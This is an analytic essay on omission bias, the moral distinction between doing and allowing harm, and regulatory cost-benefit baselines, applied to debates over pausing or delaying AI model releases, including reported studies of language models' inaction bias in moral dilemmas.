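Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the vaccine studies had not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. They questioned 103 students and 192 other adults. In both groups, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. This counts against the idea that most people prefer inaction, since even a mild preference for it should have led them to refuse the vaccine.

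Connolly and Reb blamed the earlier results partly on the measures. Participants had been asked to name a maximum acceptable death rate, which is an odd task, and a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating is easier to interpret. In their own data, people's choices depended more on the regret they expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to favour vaccination and others to oppose it. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

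Baron and Ritov (2004) replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* that they still found the bias in new data, which they collected using methods they considered appropriate. They conceded that some people prefer action, and that the bias seems to depend largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, more than on whether they act or fail to act. But they argued that omission bias is reasonable to worry about even if only a substantial minority of people show it.

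That last point seems right, because a minority can decide a close question. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Among the 103 who replied, parents who had not vaccinated their children showed omission bias more often, even after the researchers allowed for beliefs about the vaccine's danger. Readers of such a magazine may be unusual, though, and the parents could have decided against the vaccine first and only later come to judge harm from inaction more leniently.

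Connolly and Reb also ask whether the tendency is a mistake at all. The answer depends on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, which no survey can settle.

### Loss aversion and regret

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, can also lead a person to favour waiting, even without omission bias. An accident after release takes away something people already have, while a new treatment gives them something they have never had, so loss aversion would make the accident seem larger.

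Loss aversion and omission bias usually predict the same choice, because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. In 1992 Ritov and Baron separated them by telling participants that keeping things as they were would require action, while doing nothing would bring change. Participants then favoured the change. Loss aversion predicts the opposite if people measure losses from the present state. They may instead measure losses from whatever happens by default, in which case loss aversion would help to explain omission bias. Even then, it would not easily explain the parents who tolerated no vaccine deaths, because they would have to give no weight to the lives saved from flu.

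In the earlier example, a company's software will publish its model at midnight unless an engineer cancels. Omission bias favours letting the release go ahead, while loss aversion measured from the present still favours cancelling. So an engineer who would leave the model locked if that were the default, and would also cancel the timer, is not showing omission bias, though other factors may be influencing the choice.

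Regret is a feeling about a choice, not a judgment of how wrong it was. In the first experiment of their 1994 paper, Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who each made 6,000 shekels but could have made 10,000. One had kept his old shares and the other had switched to new ones. Forty-two students thought the one who kept his shares would feel better. The same number said this when both investors lost money, so the students' answers depended on whether the outcome was worse than the alternative, not on whether it was a loss. When both investors got the better of the two outcomes, slightly more students thought the one who had switched would feel better.

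Judgments of blame and regret can also differ. In the replication by Jamison and colleagues, participants judged the harmful act to be worse but thought the person who had kept silent would feel more regret. Perhaps they imagined John regretting that he had not done more to win.

Expected regret also depends on what a person will later find out. In a 1995 study, Ritov and Baron found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision-maker would learn how the choice had turned out. A company may well learn who was hurt in an accident its model caused, but it will rarely learn which patients an earlier release would have saved. Expected regret therefore probably pushes companies towards waiting, though these experiments didn't test decisions about AI.

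### Language models favour inaction too

People increasingly ask chatbots for moral advice, and some of those people may help to make AI policy. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with human participants. In dilemmas that set a cost-benefit calculation against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than 285 people from a representative American sample, according to the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. A second study with 490 people found the same bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice.

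PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that the models still showed both biases in more realistic dilemmas, while the human participants showed neither. If a bias that people show in simple experiments can disappear in more realistic dilemmas, it may also be weak in a complicated decision about releasing an AI system.

Tests of moral judgement in language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Oh and Demberg (2025) report in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers.

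Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) deal with part of this problem in *OMIT the Action* by asking every question in two versions. In one example, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless someone objects. A model that would neither give the instruction nor object lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second. The two answers have only inaction in common, so the researchers count the pair as omission bias.

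Across 218 such pairs, eight models showed this pattern between 6% and 55% of the time. Larger models did it less often. The rate was 49% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 11% for one with 70 billion. The researchers had picked dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, which raised the average rate to about 30%, compared with 17% on a random selection. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but was still inconsistent, choosing action in both versions 23% of the time. All eight models are small or well behind today's best, so the results may not apply to the systems that officials would consult now.

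### Which side would the bias favour in a pause debate?

In all these experiments the researchers decided which option was the omission, but people debating an AI pause disagree about that. A regulator who does nothing causes a delay if companies need approval before releasing a model, but allows a release if companies may go ahead unless the regulator blocks them. Omission bias would favour delay under the first system and release under the second, so anyone who accuses regulators of it has to say which system they work under.

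One of the later experiments by Spranca and colleagues gives some idea of how people decide what counts as an omission. About half of the 27 participants judged a person more leniently if the harm would have happened in that person's absence. If people reason about AI this way, they will be lenient towards a company that delays a model, because patients would also miss its benefits if the company didn't exist. They will also be lenient towards a regulator that makes the opposite choice and allows the release, because without a regulator the company would release the model and any accident would still happen.

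DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) propose in *The omission strategy* that people choose omissions because others judge them more leniently. An official who expects voters to forgive inaction has a reason to prefer it, even without sharing the voters' bias. The law can have a similar effect on companies. Baron and Ritov (1994) observed that drug companies were liable for harm from well-made vaccines but not for harm from failing to produce vaccines. David Sacks wants product liability to hold AI companies in check, and it would have the same asymmetry. A company would pay for accidents after a release but not for deaths that an earlier release would have prevented, although lost sales would still discourage delay.

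People usually regret action more than inaction, but this can reverse after an earlier loss, when they expect somebody to respond, as Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) explain in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*. A pause like OpenAI's in August, announced just after an AI system had hacked another company, may therefore seem normal, and carrying on may seem to need defending.

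Omission bias probably also depends on how an AI system does harm. A vaccine kills a child directly, but when a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the company causes the harm only indirectly. If omission bias is largely about direct causation, it should be weaker for this kind of misuse than in the vaccine studies, and it might be stronger for a system that does the damage itself. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models share a tendency to blame driverless cars, which could make people more lenient towards waiting.

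Nobody can diagnose omission bias from a person's verdict on a pause. The experiments state the outcomes, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about them. Someone who supports a pause because they expect it to prevent more deaths than it causes may be wrong about the numbers, but could hold that view with *w* at 1. To detect the bias, a researcher would have to hold the expected outcomes fixed and reverse the default, as Lee and colleagues do with the deer. Applied to a finished AI model, the test would work like this:

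| "The model stays locked unless you approve it. Will you approve it?" | "The model goes public tomorrow unless you block it. Will you block it?" | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A preference for inaction |
| Yes | Yes | A preference for action |
| Yes | No | A preference for release |
| No | Yes | A preference for waiting |

Even this test could mislead if participants drew conclusions from the default. Presumably, a legislature that requires approval before release considers unapproved models dangerous, and one that leaves release open considers most of them not dangerous. An official who answers "no" both times may be deferring to the law.

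## Is holding back a benefit the same as causing harm?

Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, someone who sets *w* below 1 when adding up the losses from a delay may not be making a mistake.

Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. It overlaps with the distinction between action and inaction that the psychologists tested, but the two don't always match. An actor can spoil a performance by not turning up, and a donor who phones a lawyer to cancel a payment has acted, but only to let a starving child die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives both examples and warns that philosophers disagree about them.

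### One person on the road, five in the water

Five people are drowning, and a driver is hurrying to the shore to save them. A man with a broken leg is lying in the road, and the driver will arrive in time only by running him over. It seems clear that the driver must stop, although five people will then die instead of one. This case, which *Doing, Allowing, and the State* adapts from the philosopher Philippa Foot, suggests that the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to help. Five deaths that the driver allows weigh less than one that he causes, so *w* is below one fifth. The reluctant parents in the vaccine experiment were much less strict, with an average *w* of one half.

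According to Foot, people do harm when they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going. They allow harm when they fail to stop the sequence, or when they remove something that would have stopped it. Running the man over would start a new sequence and violate his right against interference, whereas the five have only a right to be helped, which Foot considered weaker. Warren Quinn defended this ranking by arguing that if other people could kill the man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body.

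Quinn's reasoning fits the driver well, but it doesn't produce a fixed discount on lives. It implies that a right against harm is harder to override, and many who accept such rights think that saving enough lives can override them. Someone might refuse to kill one person to save five but agree to kill one to save five thousand, so using a single value of *w* is a simplification.

James Rachels used two cases to argue that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels adds that the intuition that killing is worse may come from prejudice, selfishness or upbringing.

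But Jones wants the boy dead, and hardly anyone who delays a medicine wants the patients dead. Quinn also replied that killing can be harder to justify than letting die even if unjustified cases of each are equally bad. Similarly, police officers need less justification to enter a house than ordinary citizens do, yet an unjustified police raid is no better than an unjustified break-in. Even Shelly Kagan, a leading critic of the distinction, thinks one matched pair proves little, because a factor can matter in some situations and not in others.

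Kagan and Jonathan Bennett raised a different objection, that nobody can explain the distinction between doing and allowing harm without making it look trivial. On Bennett's account, a person does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most would have led to it. Pouring salt on a slug is doing harm because almost anything else would have spared the slug, while leaving it in the path of a car is allowing harm because almost anything else would have left it there too. The number of alternatives has no obvious moral importance, so Bennett concluded that the distinction has none either. He suggested that people think otherwise because killing is usually easier to avoid than letting die.

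Bennett's account goes wrong in some odd cases. Suppose any movement a man makes will set off a bomb and kill someone. If he waves his arm, Bennett has to say that he merely allows the death, because most of the things he could have done would have caused it. Kagan found similar faults in other definitions. One definition compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had never existed. By that test, a king who refuses to feed his starving brother kills him, because without the king the brother would have inherited the throne.

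These objections show that the boundary between holding back a benefit and causing harm is hard to draw. That matters a lot for a ban on AI, which falls close to the boundary, but little for the driver on the road.

### Stopping someone else's rescue

A government that forbids the release of an AI system is more like someone who stops another person from throwing a rope to a drowning person than like a bystander who fails to throw one. *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993) examines cases of this kind. In one, a person leaps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and an enemy pulls the net away. In another, an accountant misunderstands his client and is about to give a tenth of her income to save people in a poor village, and she phones to stop him. Both remove help that was on its way, but the enemy seems to kill the person who jumped, while the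 client seems only to let the villagers die.

McMahan's explanation is that withdrawing help counts as letting die only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and only if the help still needs something more from that person or has not yet begun to work. The client meets both conditions, but the enemy fails the first because he provided no help.

Matthew Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as a third category, alongside doing and allowing harm. He considers it no worse than letting people die, other things being equal, but other things are not equal when the resources belong to somebody else. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also recognise a category between doing and allowing harm, and think people should give up more to avoid harms of this kind than to avoid merely allowing harm. Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a safety net as doing harm, while on Foot's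 account every removal seems to count as allowing it.

*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) contains an objection that is especially awkward for debates about AI. McMahan's test depends on whether the help uses resources that properly belong to the provider, which is already a question about what people are entitled to do. Classifying a case this way therefore can't prove who was entitled to do what. If an opponent of a ban says that the ban kills patients because the company had every right to release its model, the argument depends entirely on that right, and the two sides disagree about whether the company has it.

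McMahan was unsure how much the distinction matters. In a passage quoted on the page *doing and allowing*, he finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life.

### Four ways to delay a release

In the earlier example, a six-month delay to the diagnostic model leads to 24 deaths. Whether anyone has caused those deaths depends partly on who delayed the model.

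A developer that withholds its own model from dying patients it could help is allowing harm rather than doing it, because it did not cause their diseases and has not started helping them. It would still be allowing harm if it released the model and later switched off its servers, because the help would have depended on its continuing effort. But if hospitals had bought copies that ran on their own computers and the developer disabled them remotely, it would be doing harm on McMahan's test, because the help would no longer have depended on the developer. Allowing harm can also be wrong, for example if the developer withholds a model it promised to a hospital that has since stopped using its old system.

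A government that forbids the release of an AI system stops help that it did not provide. By McMahan's test this is doing harm, and on Hanser's view it is preventing a rescue. The government must also justify its decision to both the patients who go without the help and the company whose plans it blocks.

But the government's reason for stopping the rescue matters too. Suppose a police officer sees the driver about to run over the injured man and blocks the road. The five people drown, but the officer has not wronged them by preventing their rescue, because the driver had no right to save them that way. If releasing the model would wrongly endanger other people, a government that forbids it is in the officer's position. If the release is harmless and the officials are mistaken, the government is much more like the enemy with the net, though without the malice.

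A campaigner who asks for the ban neither does nor allows the harm in the ordinary sense, because legislators make the final choice and people usually hold whoever makes that choice responsible. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* notes an exception for anyone who encourages a wrongful act or deliberately supplies the means for it. The campaigner encourages the ban, so their share of the blame depends on whether the ban is wrong. A lobbyist who presses for an early release that leads to an accident is in the same position.

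The regulator who has not yet approved a model is the hardest to classify. Where the law forbids release without approval, the legislature has created the obstacle. An official who is still reading the test results, considered alone, is only failing to remove it, which is allowing harm. But McMahan accepts that one person can act on another's behalf or as part of a team, and the regulator and the legislature both act for the state. So the state as a whole is preventing the release for as long as the review lasts, even if nobody in the regulator's office has done anything wrong.

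### Does a government always act?

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule would say that much of this sorting is pointless for governments. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, start from research suggesting that each execution in the United States prevents about 18 murders. They know that other researchers dispute this figure, and ask readers to accept it for the sake of argument. Their reasoning then runs as follows:

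1. A government has to have some policy on murder. It can choose package A, which includes prison and other measures, or package B, which adds the death penalty.
2. Officials know that more people will be murdered under package A.
3. Choosing A is as much a decision as choosing B, even if it only means leaving old laws in place.
4. So a government that chooses A cannot excuse the extra murders as something it merely failed to prevent.
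5. If the death penalty really saves that many lives, the government may be obliged to keep it.

They apply the point to regulation in general. A court that lets a factory pollute a homeowner's air takes part in the dispute by giving the factory a right to pollute. They also think the usual reasons for treating omissions leniently don't apply to officials. A private person who had to prevent every harm would have little freedom left, but an official cannot complain of losing freedom when citizens ask for protection.

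If this is right, *w* is 1 for a government, whatever it is for a company. Officials must count in full both the patients who die if they forbid a model and the victims of any accident if they permit it. In the running example, that narrowly favours a ban, which loses 24 lives and saves 25.

Youngjae Lee (2011), in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, grants that a government cannot help acting, but he replies that it can still cause some deaths while only allowing others. He also thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. The United States repealed its national speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 deaths over the following decade to the repeal. By their reasoning, Lee says, the government killed all those people, and even an absurdly low speed limit might be morally obligatory.

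*Doing, Allowing, and the State* develops the same reply with a firefighter, who also may not run over the injured man, even on duty. A firefighter who stops does not kill the five, even though they would have lived if the firefighter had kept driving. Likewise, a government does not kill everyone who would have lived under some other policy.

Sunstein and Vermeule can answer that a government owes its citizens protection that strangers do not owe each other. Lee takes this answer seriously. He imagines a prisoner, Sophie, who can free her five children from a deadly camp by shooting another inmate, a man who murdered her husband. He doubts that she must refuse merely because shooting the man would be doing harm, while leaving her children there would be allowing it. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* counters that a bodyguard has a special reason to stop others from punching the client, but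 also a special reason not to punch the client himself. If protective duties strengthen both reasons equally, their relative weight does not change. Lee denies that they strengthen both equally. He says that someone who owes a friend money and steals from him breaks the rule against theft but has not yet broken the promise to repay.

Other objections to the death penalty argument apply less well to AI. In *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, Steiker (2005) replies that an execution is a purposeful killing, while the murders a government fails to deter are not its purpose. But officials don't aim at anyone's death when they delay or permit an AI model. *Killing in Good Conscience* warns that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify any state injustice that was expected to prevent more injustice. This worry is serious for executions or torture, but less so for a waiting period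 for software.

Sunstein and Vermeule make a good case for the accounting claim, that a government has to count the deaths on both sides, but they do not establish that it must weigh them equally. Unequal weights may count against a ban, because a government that permits a release allows a company to endanger people, whereas a government that forbids it actively stops a rescue. If deaths the government allows count at half weight and the others count in full, the weighted death toll is 12.5 for permitting the release and 24 for forbidding it. If Hanser is right that preventing a rescue is generally no worse than letting die, both count at half weight, the tolls are 12.5 and 12, and the ban is again slightly better.

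A defender of the moratorium can also compare it to the limits that states place on self-defence and private revenge. These limits sometimes leave people unable to protect themselves. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* defends them on the grounds that they make each person safer overall, so the risk is fair to impose. A moratorium might meet that standard for most people, but it is harder to defend that way to someone who expects to die within the year of a disease that the model would detect.

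### A right to medicine that does not exist yet

The same disagreement comes up in arguments about AI. Some people who want faster progress say that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical advances, and they compare a government that pauses AI to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. They argue that if a cancer patient dies because somebody blocked the cure, calling the cure a forgone benefit does not change the fact that the patient died.

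Their opponents reply that nobody has a right to benefit from future research, except perhaps research that the public has already paid for. A patient can sue a factory whose chemicals caused the cancer, but not a scientist who would have found the cure but retired a year too early, or an agency that turned down the grant. If the patient died without the cure, most people would say that the disease killed them. On this view, calling the lost benefit a "harm" places an unfair extra burden on supporters of a pause, since people demand more justification for causing harm than for failing to prevent it.

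The reply works well as a defense of a developer. Frances Kamm points out that when we let someone die, they lose only what they would have had through our help. If a company abandons its research, patients lose only what the company would have given them.

A government that pauses AI cannot use this defence so easily, because it would be blocking help that others would have given. A beggar has no right to a stranger's charity, but a passer-by who snatches the money from the stranger's hand still owes the beggar an explanation. The beggar can object to the interference without having a right to the gift. The fact that the disease starts the fatal sequence doesn't excuse the government either, just as the fire doesn't excuse the enemy who takes the net in the burning building example.

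The point about lawsuits is also weak. Sunstein and Vermeule observe that American governments are generally not liable under the constitution for failing to protect people from private violence, largely because of the limits on what judges can enforce. A patient who loses a possible cure would also struggle to prove that it would have come in time, but that lack of evidence shows little about whether anyone wronged the patient.

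The argument that a pause would do grave harm to billions also has gaps. The surgeon has a particular patient and an operation that already exists, whereas the cure a pause would delay may never arrive, or another laboratory may find it anyway. Sunstein and Vermeule are right that we shouldn't ignore victims just because we can't name them, but doubt about whether there would be a cure is a reason to count fewer of them. The analogy also assumes that whoever stops the surgeon with a gun has no good reason. If the operation might poison the hospital's water supply, someone should stop it. To condemn the pause, its critics would have to show that the research did not endanger others, or that the danger was small enough to accept.

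### Risks that nobody agreed to

The same questions apply to releasing an AI system. If the system does damage by itself, say by breaking into a hospital's network while carrying out a task, the company started the sequence of events and has done harm on Foot's account. Quinn's account gives the same answer. He imagines passengers who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but let it run because it is taking them where they want to go. He thinks they kill that person, even though they do not move, because the train is serving their purpose. A company that sees its system causing damage and leaves it running to finish the job seems to be in the same position.

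If a criminal uses the model to break into the hospital, the criminal does the harm. The company may have made the break-in possible, but if it did not mean to help criminals, it is at most partly responsible. So anyone who uses the distinction to excuse delay should also be somewhat lenient toward the company when others misuse its model, though a company that could foresee the misuse still has to count it.

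Consent matters to Quinn's theory because a right against harm gives people a say over what happens to them. Patients can agree to rely on a new diagnostic system, and customers can accept the terms of a contract, but people whose electricity fails after a cyberattack usually haven't agreed to the risk. A defender of the distinction will therefore say that a company needs a better justification for releasing a risky model than for waiting, because releasing it puts strangers in danger while waiting only fails to help them.

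A rule that required everyone's consent to every risk would forbid driving. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that a strict duty not to do harm seems to require people to do as little as possible, because almost anything a person does may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. A more workable standard, which *Doing, Allowing, and the State* applies to limits on self-help, is that a risk can be fair if imposing it on everyone leaves each person better off.

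This test can be applied to the running example, and it should cover the delay as well as the release. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model affects a country of 50 million people who are all equally exposed. Waiting six months gives each person about a 0.48-in-a-million chance of dying for lack of the model, because 24 people die that way. Releasing it immediately gives each person an extra 0.5-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident, because it adds 25 expected deaths. Nobody would have much reason to object to either choice.

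If all 24 deaths would occur among 100,000 people with a disease that doctors often miss, the delay would give each of them a 240-in-a-million chance of dying, which is 480 times the extra risk from an accident. These patients would reject the delay, and the other 49.9 million people, who gain nothing from the model, would reject the release. Neither group has consented to what the other prefers. A society might still choose release as a general policy, just as people let ambulances speed because anyone may need one someday. That reasoning works only if the risks and benefits even out over many releases, which cannot happen if one of them kills everybody.

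Staged release can avoid some of this by offering the model first to people who accept the risk. It suits a diagnostic system whose main danger is a wrong diagnosis, since the patients who might benefit are also the ones it might harm. It helps much less with a model that could shut down a power grid, because early users cannot consent on behalf of everyone else who needs electricity.

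## Against what baseline should a delay be measured?

A regulator choosing between a pause, a staged release and an immediate release needs a baseline, which is the course of events against which to count each option's gains and losses. People who argue about AI use at least three baselines, and they rarely say which one they are using.

A frozen baseline is the world as it is today. People use it when they compare cancer deaths in a future with AI to this year's, or future AI-assisted hacking to this year's hacking. Both comparisons probably exaggerate what AI will do, since doctors and criminals would find new methods without AI.

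A projected baseline is a forecast of what will happen if nobody adopts the policy. For a proposed pause, it includes the release the pause would postpone, the products rivals would launch, and the deaths and accidents that would happen anyway.

A best-alternative baseline compares a pause with the best other option available. This applies the idea of opportunity cost. If a staged release would prevent nearly as much harm as a pause and lose fewer benefits, comparing the pause only with an immediate release makes the pause look better than it is.

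### One pause, three scores

Suppose releasing a model immediately would bring benefits worth 100 and expected harms worth 60. A six-month pause would bring benefits of 90 and harms of 40, and a staged release would bring benefits of 95 and harms of 42. The company will release the model immediately unless somebody stops it, so immediate release is the projected baseline.

| Option | Benefits | Expected harms | Score against the world today | Score against immediate release | Score against the best other option |
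|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | 95 | 42 | +53 | +13 | +3 |
| Six-month pause | 90 | 40 | +50 | +10 | -3 |
| Immediate release | 100 | 60 | +40 | 0 | -13 |

The pause scores +50, +10 or -3 depending on the baseline, so a supporter can call it a great success and a critic can call it a mistake even if they agree on every estimate. But the options rank in the same order on all three baselines. For the frozen and projected baselines, this is because the analyst subtracts the same number from every option. On the best-alternative baseline, each option is compared with the best of the others, so only the top-ranked option can score above zero.

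The choice of baseline therefore misleads people mainly when they judge one option by itself. Whether a pause would do more good than harm depends on the baseline, but which of the three options is best does not.

This is true when the analyst subtracts harms from benefits, but it may not be when the analyst uses ratios. If the harms of the staged release rise from 42 to 43, its benefits on the frozen baseline are 2.21 times its harms, compared with 2.25 times for the pause, so the pause looks better. Against immediate release, the staged release gives up 5 in benefits to avoid 17 in harms, a ratio of 3.4, while the pause gives up 10 to avoid 20, a ratio of 2. The staged release now looks better, although only the baseline has changed. Benefits minus harms are still higher for the staged release, at 52 compared with 50 for the pause.

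A bad forecast does more damage than an odd reference point. Suppose a rival will release a similar model next month whether or not the company pauses, and most customers and criminals will switch to it. The pause now gives up only 4 in benefits but avoids only 2 in harms, so its net value is 96 minus 58, or 38. If the figures for immediate release stay the same, its net value is 40, which makes it the better choice. An analyst who assumed that competitors would release nothing new would have recommended the pause.

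### What American regulators have to compare

In the United States, federal agencies analyse major regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under the 2003 version, which applies today, the baseline is the agency's best assessment of how the world would look without the rule. This baseline is a projection, so agencies have to consider how markets will develop, what other rules will take effect and how many firms will comply. They may assume that the future will resemble the present if that is a reasonable forecast, which it seldom would be for AI. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice makes a big difference to the results, agencies should consider reporting results against more than one.

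Agencies should also normally analyse at least three options, including one stricter and one more lenient than the option they prefer, and consider different starting dates. Comparing several options matters in a case like the invented pause, which scores +10 against immediate release and so would pass a simple test of whether benefits exceed costs. Nobody would notice that a staged release was better unless it was one of the options analysed.

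Under the 2003 guidance, the cost of banning a product is the net benefit that its buyers and makers lose, after allowing for substitutes. American regulators have therefore officially accepted for more than 20 years that forgone benefits count as a cost. The allowance for substitutes is the same correction that reduced the delay cost from 60 deaths to 24 in the example of the diagnostic model. A regulator estimating the cost of an AI pause would break the government's own guidance by ignoring what users would lose, or by assuming that they had no alternatives.

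Agencies must analyze uncertainty more thoroughly when a rule would have effects of $1 billion a year or more, as a pause on frontier AI surely would. They must assign probabilities to the main uncertainties and show the range of possible results. If the problem is a lack of data, an agency may treat waiting for more as a separate option, but it must weigh the benefits of the delay against its costs.

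When an agency cannot quantify an important effect, it should carry out a break-even analysis, which works out how large the effect would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. Suppose a pause would cost $20 billion in forgone benefits and might prevent a catastrophe costing $4 trillion, but nobody can say how much it would lower the chance of that catastrophe. Since $20 billion is half of one per cent of $4 trillion, the pause breaks even if it lowers the chance by half a percentage point. The threshold of about three quarters of a point in the comparison between Grace and Andreessen is the same kind of figure. It shows what people need to argue about, but it is not evidence that a pause would achieve the reduction.

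In practice, agencies often fall short of the guidance. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored agencies from 0 to 5 on how well they had described the world without their rule, and the average for 2008 to 2010 was 2.4. Of 72 rules, four scored zero, meaning that the baseline was unclear or missing, and another 15 scored one, meaning that the agency had asserted a baseline without evidence. Those scores are old, but Robinson (2025) observes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the analyses of many major regulations still lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some contain no figures for benefits. These rules are often about familiar things like air pollution and vehicle safety. Forecasting the state of AI two years ahead, with and without a pause, would be much harder.

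### A revision that lasted about a year

OMB revised the Circular in November 2023 for the first time in 20 years, but the baseline hardly changed. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 text with the draft revision and found that agencies were supposed to use a "no-action" baseline under both, which meant forecasting the world without the regulation.

Other changes would have mattered more for a decision about AI. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the final version set a default discount rate of 2%. The 2003 rates are 3% and 7%. A loss of 100 in 20 years counts as about 67 at 2% but about 26 at 7%, so the revision gave more weight to both the distant disasters a pause might prevent and the distant benefits it might postpone. Agencies could also, in some cases, count effects on people in other countries, and they could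 give extra weight to gains and losses for poorer people. They had to extend the analysis far enough into the future to capture all the important effects. The revision also encouraged agencies to run pilot projects before choosing a rule if they had enough time and money, which is close to the reasoning behind staged release.

Sources disagree about when the government withdrew the revision. Robinson gives January 2025, as does Cordes's *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), while Febrizio and colleagues give February. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on January 31 in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), which directed OMB's head to revoke the new Circular and bring back the old one. OMB did so on February 12, according to a list of memoranda from the office. By then, agencies had been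 using the revision for about 11 months for proposed rules and six weeks for most final rules.

OMB lists no further change to the Circular through June 2026. An American regulator who proposed an AI pause now would therefore follow the 2003 version, focusing on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and reporting effects abroad separately. This narrower focus matters little if benefits and harms are spread evenly around the world, because it shrinks both, but it matters a lot if Americans would get most of a model's benefits and other countries would suffer much of the harm, or the reverse.

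### When the law has already chosen

The Circular covers regulations, so a company that delays its own model doesn't have to analyse anything, and Congress could pass a moratorium without a cost-benefit analysis. But if Congress passed a general law and left an agency to write the details, the agency would have to decide whether its baseline was the world before the law or the world after it.

Suppose Congress adopted the waiting period that Amodei proposes, setting it at 60 days, and a regulator used its authority under the law to extend it to 90. The regulator's rule would delay each model's use in research by 90 days compared with the situation before the law, but by only 30 compared with the 60 days the law already required. A regulator who wanted to make the delay look short would prefer the second figure, and could say that Congress was responsible for the other 60 days.

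According to *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), agencies writing rules to implement a new law must currently use the world before the law as the baseline in their main analysis. They may add a comparison with the world after the law to show the effect of their own choices. This seems right, because patients and customers lose all 90 days whichever branch of government is responsible.

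Voluntary delays cause a similar problem. If Anthropic would keep its 14-day wait without a law, a legal wait of 60 days would add only 46 days. But if Anthropic were waiting only because it expected a law, those 14 days would be an effect of the law too. Robinson warned OMB that mixing early compliance with the effects of a rule could lead to misleading conclusions, and recommended separating the two. This may be difficult with AI, since companies have several reasons for their pauses and may not know how much the prospect of regulation contributed.

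### Britain and the European Union

The Green Book, the British Treasury's guidance for officials on appraising public spending and regulation, compares policies with "business as usual". In the 2022 edition, this means that current arrangements continue as if nobody had adopted the proposal, even if that would be unacceptable. Things still happen under this baseline, and it still has costs. An unchanged policy on AI, for example, would still require staff to deal with accidents.

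The Green Book also advises officials to adjust their estimates explicitly for optimism, because people who propose projects tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. In a debate about pausing AI, this adjustment would apply equally to a developer's forecast of future cures and a safety researcher's forecast of how much a year of extra work would achieve. British officials also calculate break-even figures, which they call "switching values".

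The British discount rate is 3.5%, which Cordes breaks down into 1.5% for people's preference for having things sooner and 2% for economic growth, assuming future people will be richer. Because of the growth part, the rate should be higher if advanced AI made people much richer, since an extra dollar would be worth less to them, and lower if AI caused a disaster that made them poorer. A single rate can't be right for both futures, though the choice of rate would make little difference for a delay of a few months.

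The European Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines (2021) use much the same baseline. Officials describe how a problem would develop if the EU did not change its policy, given existing laws and the measures member states are likely to adopt themselves. For a European pause, the baseline would therefore include the AI Act, the EU's existing law on AI, and only the further delay caused by the pause would count.

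All three governments thus tell their officials to use a forecast as the baseline instead of current conditions, and to compare several options. They all treat inaction as having consequences. They differ more on discount rates and on whose gains and losses to include.

### A ledger that leaves out the benefits

Executive Order 14192 brought back the old Circular. It also requires an American agency that proposes a new regulation to name at least ten existing ones to repeal. In the 2025 fiscal year, the savings from an agency's repeals had to be significantly greater than the total cost of its new rules. Since then, OMB has set each agency a yearly cost allowance.

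Under Clark's guidance, agencies add up the costs of new rules and subtract the cost savings from repeals, discounting both at 7%. They leave the benefits of new rules, and the benefits that people lose through repeals, out of this total. For example, if an agency has always counted lower medical bills as a benefit of a safety rule, it must exclude them from the total both when it introduces the rule and when it repeals it.

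Suppose a regulator imposes the six-month pause from the invented example, and a later administration repeals it in time for an immediate release:

| Step | Change in AI's benefits | Change in expected harms | Net effect | Entry in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposing the pause | -10 | -20 | +10 | A cost of 10, plus ten repeals to find |
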